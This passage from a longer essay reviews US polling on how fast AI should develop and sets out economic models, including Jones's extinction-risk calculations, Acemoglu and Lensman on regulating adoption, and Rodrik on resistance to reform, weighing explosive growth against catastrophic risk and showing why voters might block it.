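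A similar share say "too fast" whether pollsters ask about AI's development or its use. The "about right" share is lower in the Pew poll, where 16% said they were not sure. Perhaps some people without a view choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. This is only a guess, because the polls are months apart and sampled different groups.

"Too fast" doesn't tell anyone what speed people would prefer, or whether they want to delay the technology or forgo it.

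Pollsters get bigger majorities for caution when they state a purpose for each choice. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite possible errors. Few people like errors, so the poll is weak evidence of how much progress they would give up to avoid them. In 2023 the think tank AI Policy Institute had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

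The same public can look hostile to AI or evenly split, depending on how a survey asks people what they feel about it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited or more concerned, and 52% said more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% equally both. Global Times' *Real challenge for development of AI in US may be at home* (2026) cites a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which 39% said AI does more harm than good and 9% said the opposite, leaving about half who said neither. But when the Foundation for American Innovation, which published *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, asked voters whether AI would be more helpful or more harmful in the future, 42% said helpful and 39% harmful. Many people in the middle may lean towards "helpful" when they think about the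 future, though the polls also sampled different groups.

In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though AI has become far more capable and many more people use it.

Almost all these polls are American, and Americans may be unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

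### China and the missing gains

Some polls about AI mention competition with a rival country. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid progress (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). But when TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, polled 1,978 voters a month earlier, 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025).

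These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about China without wanting to take more risks to beat it. Milder questions get answers in between. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, and about eight in ten thought the same of keeping AI under human control.

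CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults, finds that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also want the country to develop it faster than China. The country could do both only if China slowed down too. Fox News asked voters to choose between roughly these two goals, and most chose to be careful.

None of these questions offered people a large rise in income. Most people told AP-NORC that growing the US economy was very or extremely important, but AP-NORC asked this separately from its question about speed and didn't specify an amount of growth. RealClearPolling cites a question in which only 12% of respondents would support a local data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50, but they apparently weren't told what they might gain.

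Most people don't seem to expect much economic gain from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expect AI to benefit medical research, but only 19% expect it to benefit the economy. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. People who say AI is moving too fast are therefore probably not rejecting a tenfold rise in income, because few believe AI would bring them one. The optimism about medical research is more encouraging for Shulman's view that voters would support growth for the sake of cures.

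### Why people use what worries them

In the Pew survey from February 2026, 49% of adults said they used AI chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 12% must therefore use chatbots and hold that view, and the true figure is probably much higher. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that in adults' personal lives, the share using AI every day rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share never using it fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same period.

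For its article in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments. She is also frustrated that the president opposes regulating AI, and she worries about what it will do to children.

She isn't contradicting herself. If she stopped using AI, she would have to write all her assignments herself, and AI would develop just as fast. Like the residents of the imaginary town in the previous section, she gains from using AI even if she would rather everyone used less of it. Her use shows that AI is worth its price to her, but not that she would vote for an economy in which AI does almost everything.

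Workers seem to see this difference between themselves and society. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, finds that those in Britain and the United States think AI is worse for society than for themselves. In the CBS News survey, more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. These results are consistent with each person gaining from using AI while the losses fall on everyone, but they don't prove it, since people often judge their own lives more kindly than the state of their country.

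Much of today's use is also far from full automation. In the YouGov survey *AI Usage poll results*, 60% of respondents had used AI to look up an answer and 35% to amuse themselves. At work, some people may use AI only because their employer expects it or their colleagues would otherwise outpace them.

Where people use AI also doesn't show where they most want it. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with usage records from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of its use. Early users were probably people whose work suited a chatbot, or who liked trying new software.

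Poll answers have the opposite weakness, because people can say that AI is moving too fast without naming anything they would give up to slow it down. Figures on use are the better guide to what people will do if nobody organises a collective choice. They suggest that adoption would continue even if a large majority were uneasy about it.

### Asking about growth itself

None of these surveys asked people to choose between growth rates with stated gains, losses and risks. The forum reader's question about a raise from $100,000 to $300,000 came closer, but it left out the losses and was about one person's income. A survey could ask something like this, with incomes in today's money:

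> Your country is choosing between two paths for the next ten years. On the first, the economy grows by 3% a year. A household that has $60,000 a year now will have about $81,000 a year by the end, and most adults will still work for pay. On the second, the economy grows by 30% a year. The same household will have about $830,000 a year by the end, but few people will still work for pay, and most household income will come from the government. The second path adds a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that kills millions of people. Other large countries have agreed to follow whichever path yours chooses. Which path would you vote for?

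Researchers would randomly vary the details. Some people would read that the household gets $200,000 because most of the gains go to the owners of machines. Others would read that the added risk is 1 in 1,000, or that a rival country will choose fast growth regardless. If 60% chose fast growth when everyone shared the gains, but only 35% did when owners kept most of them, the difference in sharing would account for 25 percentage points of support.

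*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures whether people reject autonomous weapons on moral principle. It notes that studying objections that depend on results would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, the harm to civilians or the strategic consequences. Similarly, people who reject 30% growth under every version of the survey probably object on principle, while those whose answers change between versions are weighing the terms.

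The survey should also let people say they have no opinion, and ask the same people again a month later. If many switched sides for no apparent reason, they probably had no settled preference. Adding a third path, with growth of 10% a year, and asking people to rank all three would show whether majority preferences form a cycle, as in the example of the three voting blocs. Another group could answer a private version in which only the respondent receives the higher income. If far more people accepted the private raise than voted for the fast path, the difference would measure how badly individual choices predict collective ones.

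To get closer to reflective preferences, some participants could spend several days questioning experts and debating one another before they answered. Even they would have to imagine a life that nobody has lived. Many would also doubt that a government would send them $830,000 a year, so the researchers would need to ask how far people believed the offer and compare the answers of those who did and those who didn't.

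## How much risk a well-informed society would accept for growth

Surveys can't yet show how people would weigh explosive growth against its dangers. Several economists have instead assumed that society knows what it wants, written those wants as a formula, and calculated how much risk an imaginary planner acting for everyone should accept. The answers vary widely depending on a few numbers, some of which nobody knows.

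### When to switch the machine off

The simplest of these models is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose argument about weak links appeared earlier. He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but each year has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society can use it for *T* years and then switch it off for good, after which consumption stays constant.

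After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). Let *u*(*c*) measure how good a year of life is at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Society should then choose *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*)).

Using the AI a little longer brings more growth, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also puts everything at risk, at a cost of *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when

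*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. Then the right side is 10, so society should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion.

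If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, after consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

If the coefficient is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility is 7 − 1/*c*, and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1. That value reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 of today's level, a rise of 57%. This takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Both results match the ones Jones reports.

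His paper stops at 10% growth, but the same rule works for the 30% that defines explosive growth.

| Risk aversion | Growth | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 80 | 26 billion times today's | 55% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 5.0 | 4.4 times today's | 5% |

A society with a risk aversion of 2 would accept explosive growth, but only for about five years. Tripling the growth rate would make it much richer by the time it stopped, but would hardly change how long it was willing to continue. A society with logarithmic utility would accept a better-than-even chance of extinction to become 26 billion times as rich, but it is hard to believe that anyone has such preferences.

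These figures all assume that society should start at all, which is true only if *g* ÷ *δ* is above 6, whatever society's risk aversion. The yearly risk must therefore be below about 1.7% at 10% growth and below 5% at 30% growth. If the yearly risk in Jones's original example were 2% instead of 1%, the 40 years would drop to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

### Why extra income soon stops mattering

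With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7, however much people consume. It is 6 today, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Raising consumption to 1.57 times today's level would achieve more than a third of the possible gain.

Nobody knows which coefficient describes society best, and underestimating risk aversion can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose people have a risk aversion of 2, but a planner assumes logarithmic utility and uses the AI for 40 years. Expected wellbeing falls to 22% below today's level. If people instead have logarithmic utility and the planner stops after 4.5 years, expected wellbeing still rises by 3%, although 12% was possible. On these numbers, a planner who is unsure how risk-averse people are has a reason to be careful.

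Modeling society as a single planner also hides disagreements about risk. With a risk aversion of 2, everyone wants to stop when their own consumption reaches 1.57 times the current American average, but people start at different levels. Someone who now consumes half the average would want to continue for about 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average is already past the stopping point and would never switch the AI on. Jones notes that people in poor countries would therefore accept more danger than people in rich ones.

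Jones also assumes that an economy without AI doesn't grow, which makes refusal look worse than it is. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds growth of 2% a year after society turns the AI off. With near-logarithmic utility, growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the optimal time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With a risk aversion of 2, society should not start using it unless it discounts the future by more than 7% a year. The change matters less if AI brings 30% growth. A society with a risk aversion of 2 that discounts the future at 4% would use the AI for about three and a half years instead of five.

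### A chance to live to 200

The answers change a lot if AI also makes people live longer. In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and if it adopts AI, it faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows faster and the death rate may halve, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

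The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept. Jones doesn't report results for 30% growth, so those columns are calculated here using his formula.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, half the deaths | 30% growth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
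| 3 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

A society with a risk aversion of 2 would accept only about two percentage points of extra risk to go from 10% growth to infinite consumption, but more than twenty percentage points to halve its death rate.

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% annual chance of dying, so a person's future is currently worth 50 years of life. If the death rate halved, it would be worth about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer life would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if no one became richer.

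This supports Shulman's prediction that voters would want growth for the sake of cures, but it also suggests they would want the cures far more than the growth. If medical AI could halve deaths without explosive growth, a society with a risk aversion of 2 would have little reason to accept extra danger for the growth itself.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant in this case, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself have no reason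 to accept the 91% figure.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse, and he accepts that this could justify more caution.

His second model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, but the same formula can be used to roughly estimate the harm from waiting. If risk aversion is 2 and AI would bring 30% growth and halve deaths, delaying it for a year is about as bad as adding 0.7 of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, or less bad if the risk is already high. A year's delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worthwhile, even counting the people who died while waiting.

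Short delays don't always improve welfare, however. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%. If the pause lowers that risk by a tenth or a twentieth, it improves welfare only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the reduction is the larger one or society discounts the future lightly. The largest gain is about 3%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. A society with near-logarithmic utility gains more because it plans to use the AI for decades, so it benefits from the lower yearly risk for much longer.

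### Buying safety

Instead of giving up growth, society could pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the dollar value that American agencies put on a life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a death risk of roughly 0.3%.

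In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Counting only the lives of people alive now, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of output.

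Jones then varies the assumptions at random over ten million trials. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of output and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the trials. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does too little to reduce it. In the main example, the best level would fall to zero if spending were five times less effective. The weakest part of the calculation is therefore the assumed effect of spending, for which Jones has no measurements. His business school quotes him as saying that he can't give the exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

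Such spending need not slow growth if it comes out of consumption, as it does in Jones's model. But if it came out of investment, growth would fall. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where a saving rate of 20% produces growth of 30%, taking 15.8% of output away from investment would cut growth to about 6%.

Safety research can also use the computing power that would otherwise speed up AI itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety for a time and then follows its original development plan late. If the laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, research that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth after a one-year delay, which leaves more for safety work.

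In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and delays each stage of development by at most a year. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value they would have received in the first two years. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. But if losing control is about as bad as extinction, even an 8% risk is more than a society with a risk aversion of 2 should accept for growth alone.

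Gan's result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, a regulator can't meet both a monthly limit on danger and a one-year limit on delay. If it is much less productive, meeting the same limit on danger could require years of delay.

### Why a faster technology can deserve a slower start

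In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suppose instead that society doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous and learns over time. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which society discovers that the new technology does serious harm wherever people use it. Only some sectors could then return to the old technology.

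Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the model's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster striking when it can't switch back. The planner therefore lets the safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous ones last, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows that no disaster is coming.

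The other numbers in the example are growth of 2% with the old technology, a discount rate of 4%, a one-in-two chance that a sector caught by a disaster can't switch back, and yearly damage of between one and five times what the sector produces. Acemoglu and Lensman compare a new technology that raises growth to 2.6% with one that raises it to 3.8%. Their switching condition gives these dates:

| Sectors | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
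|---|---|---|
| Least harmful switch after | 18 years | 9 years |
| Most harmful switch after | 43 years | 59 years |

A technology that improves faster should enter the safest sectors sooner but take longer to reach the whole economy. There are two reasons to delay its use in the dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement means more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's total value into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses little of that value.

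In Jones's first model, by contrast, raising growth from 10% to 30% lengthens the time for which society should use AI, whether risk aversion is 1 or 2, provided the yearly risk of extinction stays at 1%. Extinction kills everyone however capable the AI that caused it, so the harm doesn't grow with the AI's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that it does grow is probably right for other dangers, such as AI-written disinformation or cyberattacks.

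Their model can't handle explosive growth because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate of 4%. Otherwise the future would be infinitely valuable and the planner couldn't compare policies. They also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich people as to poor ones. With a risk aversion of 2, extra income would be worth less as people got richer, so the distant future would count for less and one of their two reasons for going slowly would be weaker. The case for caution would then depend mainly on damage that grows with the technology.

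### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology, and this assumption matters just as much. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use.

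His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage of 3. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering the harm after the first period equals the share of the economy that used AI. With lab learning, let that chance be one in two regardless of use. If both periods count equally, the planner should choose the following levels of use in the first period:

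| How society learns | Can it undo adoption? | 30% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 58% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, the planner compares the benefit of 1 with the expected damage, which is 0.9 in one column and 1.05 in the other. If society learns by using AI and can stop, even the more pessimistic planner adopts it everywhere. This planner expects to lose 0.05 in the first period but gain 0.65 in the second, because society continues only if AI has proved safe.

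If society can't undo AI adoption, the chance to learn about AI's harm by using it would lead an optimist to adopt more slowly and a pessimist to adopt faster, and both would try AI in about half the economy. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead, both should wait.

So the case for delay depends on the kind of harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Some of these harms appear only when millions of people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a test but affect how people treat one another once everyone uses it. Society would learn little about such effects by waiting. It also can't change course after going extinct, so only tests and warning signs can help with that danger.

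Society can also change how reversible AI adoption is. Gans suggests preparing for harm, for example through better social security, stronger cybersecurity or licensed private regulators that can react quickly. He also suggests funding alternative kinds of AI, so that society can switch if the dominant kind proves harmful. Measures like these could make it safer to adopt AI quickly and learn what effects it has.

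### Why firms would go faster than the planner

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms switch to a new technology too early because each receives everything its sector produces but bears only part of the damage from a disaster. In their illustration, a firm in the most harmful sector bears about 45% of the damage. With the faster technology, it would switch after about 40 years, while the planner would wait 59.

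Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. If AI does the least harm to firms in the sectors where it does the most harm to others, firms will adopt it first in its most dangerous uses.

Extinction differs because a firm's owners would die along with everyone else, but the owners still leave almost all of the loss out of their decision. Suppose a company with 10,000 owners can earn $50 billion by releasing an AI system that adds 0.1% to the chance that everyone dies. If each owner values her own life at $10 million, the added risk costs the owners a total of $100 million, far less than they would earn. At the same value per life, it costs the 340 million people in the United States about $3.4 trillion. So owners who are fully informed and value their own lives as much as anyone else does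 can still choose a release that the planner would refuse.

Jones thinks that AI laboratories have huge effects on other people, and that the outcome without government action is almost certainly inefficient. Competition adds to the problem. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner counts the ruin of both rivals, and so requires a larger gain before deploying AI than either rival would.

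However, as Gans points out, economists usually worry that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly. The inventor of a cure, for example, captures only part of its value to patients, so she may invest less than society would like. Acemoglu and Lensman rule this out by assuming that firms keep everything they produce. If the main benefit of AI is longer life, as Jones's second model suggests, much of that benefit could go to people other than the firms' owners. Firms might then be too slow with medical uses while being too fast with dangerous ones.

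A tax could bring the market closer to the planner's pace. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the tax would have to equal the expected damage each sector imposes on others, and would have to fall over time if society becomes confident quickly enough. A single tax rate for the whole economy can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. To change the order, the government could ban the technology from the most harmful sectors until a set date. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research.

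Making firms pay for harm changes what they do, sometimes by a lot. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after firms faced the prospect of wider legal liability. Whether that was a success depends on how many of the missing implants would have been harmful.

A regulator also has to allow for firms knowing things it doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that learns at least as much as the regulator, by waiting and by expanding the technology, but suffers less from failure or gains more from success than society does. They recommend a limit on how far the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence comes in. A firm that privately learns bad news can still expand more slowly. They prove that no other kind of policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm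 has learned. But to set the limit, the regulator has to solve the planner's problem, which requires knowing how society weighs the gains against the harm.

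## Why voters may refuse a change that would benefit most of them

Voters care about how a change will affect them personally as well as whether it does more good than harm overall, and they often can't tell how it will affect them until it has happened. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, argue that this uncertainty alone can lead a majority to vote down a change that would leave a majority better off. The voters in their argument are rational, look ahead, don't mind risk and know exactly how much the country as a whole would gain.

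### A hundred voters

Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, gives the simplest version on page 37. A reform would raise the incomes of 51 people by 5 zlotys each and lower the incomes of the other 49 by 1 zloty each. The total gain is

(51 × 5) − (49 × 1) = 206 zlotys.

If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that 49 of the winners know they will win, but the other 51 voters can't tell how they will fare. They know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of them therefore expects

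((2 × 5) − (49 × 1)) ÷ 51 = −0.76 zlotys

and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49 because two people who would have gained from it had no way of knowing that.

If a government imposed the same reform without a vote, those two people would soon learn that they benefit, and a majority would want to keep it. But if voters reject the reform, nobody learns who would have benefited, so the same 51 people have the same reason to refuse next time.

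Uncertainty can also make voters accept a change that most of them will regret. In another example from Fernandez and Rodrik, scaled to 100 voters, 10 people are sure to gain 0.3 each. Of the remaining 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but nobody knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes and 70 people lose. These 70 can repeal the reform at the next vote. Voters therefore correct this mistake but not the mistake of rejecting a reform that would have benefited most of them, which favors the status quo.

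Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why business owners in several countries opposed opening the economy to trade but later became the policy's staunchest defenders. Authoritarian governments imposed the policy in South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Something similar happened in Poland under democracy. The government rushed through market reforms from January 1990, public support fell as unemployment rose, and the former Communists won the election of September 1993. Rodrik says the new government still did not dare to undo the reforms.

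Ciccone's 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argues that uncertainty does not generally favour the existing arrangement. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, some workers pay to retrain for the industry that gains. Once they have paid, they vote to keep the reform, even if they would have opposed it had they known the cost in advance. Uncertainty can therefore also produce lasting reforms that better-informed voters would have rejected.

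Ciccone also points out that if all voters are equally uncertain, a reform passes exactly when total gains exceed total losses. In Rodrik's example, all 100 voters would then vote yes, because each would expect to gain 2.06 zlotys. The reform fails only because 49 winners already know who they are, which leaves the other 51 voters with much worse odds.

### Who would gain from automation

Under full automation, people would live on what they own and what the state pays them. People with large, diversified shareholdings could be fairly confident of gaining. Most wage earners couldn't know whether they would end up as owners, recipients of generous transfers, or neither. They resemble Rodrik's 51 uncertain voters, but explosive growth could make the possible gains so large that even a small chance of winning would be worth more, in money, than the likely loss. Their votes would therefore depend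 much more on their attitudes to risk than in the original argument.

Suppose a wage earner expects her income either to rise tenfold or to fall sharply. The table shows how likely the rise has to be before she votes yes, depending on her coefficient of risk aversion, the same measure used in the previous section's models. A coefficient of zero means she cares only about her average income.

| Risk aversion | If losers keep a tenth of their income | If losers keep half |
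|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |
| 2 | 91% | 53% |

A voter with a risk aversion of 2 would refuse the change even with a 90% chance of becoming ten times as rich, because the remaining 10% would leave her destitute. Fernandez and Rodrik similarly argue in a footnote that if people dislike risk, a larger reform may only harden their opposition, since it also increases uncertainty.

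Rodrik also divides the income that a reform moves between groups by the total gain it creates. With his illustrative numbers, removing a tariff shifts five pesos for every peso gained, which helps explain why free trade causes so many fights. If full automation raised output from 100 to 1,000 and wiped out wages of 60, it would shift only about 0.07 for every unit gained, which makes it look politically easy. But this ratio counts a lost peso the same whether the loser has savings or is about to lose her home, and it doesn't show whether anyone will compensate her.

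Retraining would also do less to win people over. The workers Ciccone describes come to support the reform because they can move to an industry that gains from it. With full automation, no industry would need their labour, so they could share in the gains only by acquiring property or an entitlement to state support.

Voters may simply underestimate the benefits of reform. Bet On It's *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform* criticises Rodrik for refusing, as a matter of method, to consider that they might do so systematically. That could well be true of AI, which few Americans in the Annenberg survey expected to benefit the economy. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A good growth forecast might change the mind of a voter who underestimates the gains, but Rodrik's 51 voters already know the total gain and still vote no.

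The argument so far assumes that automation needs political approval. Trade reform does, because a government has to remove the tariff, but a firm can usually replace workers with software unless a law or contract forbids it. Where nothing forbids it, a law against AI is the change that has to win a majority, and voters may be just as unsure whether they would gain from that law. Their reluctance to change the existing rules would then help automation. It would hold automation back mainly where firms need permission first, for example in licensed professions.

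Automation may also reach people one occupation at a time. Rodrik mentions a model by Shang-Jin Wei in which a sequence of reforms can succeed politically where a single sweeping reform would fail. Suppose 100 voters work in ten occupations of equal size. When an occupation is automated, each of its members loses 5 and everyone else gains 0.5. Ten separate proposals would each pass by 90 votes to 10. By the end, every voter would have lost 5 and gained 4.5, so everyone would be worse off. If the ten proposals came as one package, all 100 voters would reject it, even with the same preferences.

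### People with something to protect

Sometimes the people who would lose from a change know it in advance. In *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1992), some voters have skills that depend on resources that growth would draw away to other uses. They may vote for stagnation if nobody can buy their votes with a share of the gains. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) describes a long cycle in which people who mastered the last new technology have enough political influence to prohibit the next one, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy.

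By this reasoning, people who have spent years acquiring a valuable skill, such as doctors and lawyers, would resist AI, though they would be more likely to delay it than to stop it permanently. If a profession's 40-year-olds could block the change until they retired, the delay might be 25 years. Once AI had replaced most skills, the owners of successful AI companies would be the ones with a position to protect, and they might seek rules against newer rivals.

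In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubt that people who lose only money explain much of why growth is blocked. The Luddites and many other skilled workers failed to stop the machines that replaced them. And a group strong enough to ban a technology ought to be able to allow it and tax the proceeds instead. They argue that the groups that block growth are those that hold political power and expect growth to take it away.

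In their model, a ruler owns the old technology, which earns a profit of Π. If a rival brings in a better one, the ruler can tax it and collect *R*. Staying in power is worth a further *T*. The ruler keeps power with probability *q* after blocking the new technology and *s* after allowing it, and blocking costs *C*. The ruler blocks if

(*q* − *s*) × *T* + Π − *s* × *R* > *C*.

Suppose the profit is 10, tax revenue is 30, power is worth 100 and the blocking cost is 5. If the ruler is certain to stay in power either way, the left side is −20, and the ruler allows the technology and taxes it. If allowing it cuts the chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, the left side is 35, and the ruler blocks it. At these odds, the ruler would still allow the technology if growth were large enough to raise tax revenue above 90.

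Acemoglu and Robinson use this to interpret the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners stood to lose money from industry in all four places. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political power, and they didn't try to stop industrialization. In Russia and Austria-Hungary the ruling elites feared that industry would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative. Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), adds that elites rarely block growth if they face strong political competition or are very secure. They are more likely to block it when they face little competition but could still lose power.

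A secure dictator should therefore welcome AI, especially if it can do the work of police and soldiers, while a less secure one may ban the uses that help opponents organise. In a democracy, voters could lose political power if full automation meant that the state no longer needed its citizens, as Shulman fears would happen in dictatorships. They would then have reason to refuse the growth even if it would make them richer for some years, because they might not be able to defend their new incomes afterwards.

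### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts recently showed how much change an identifiable group of losers can hold back. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike from October 1 to 3, 2024, and its members ratified a new contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the employers, on February 25, 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025). FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, while The Maritime Executive says the contract covers about 35 ports.

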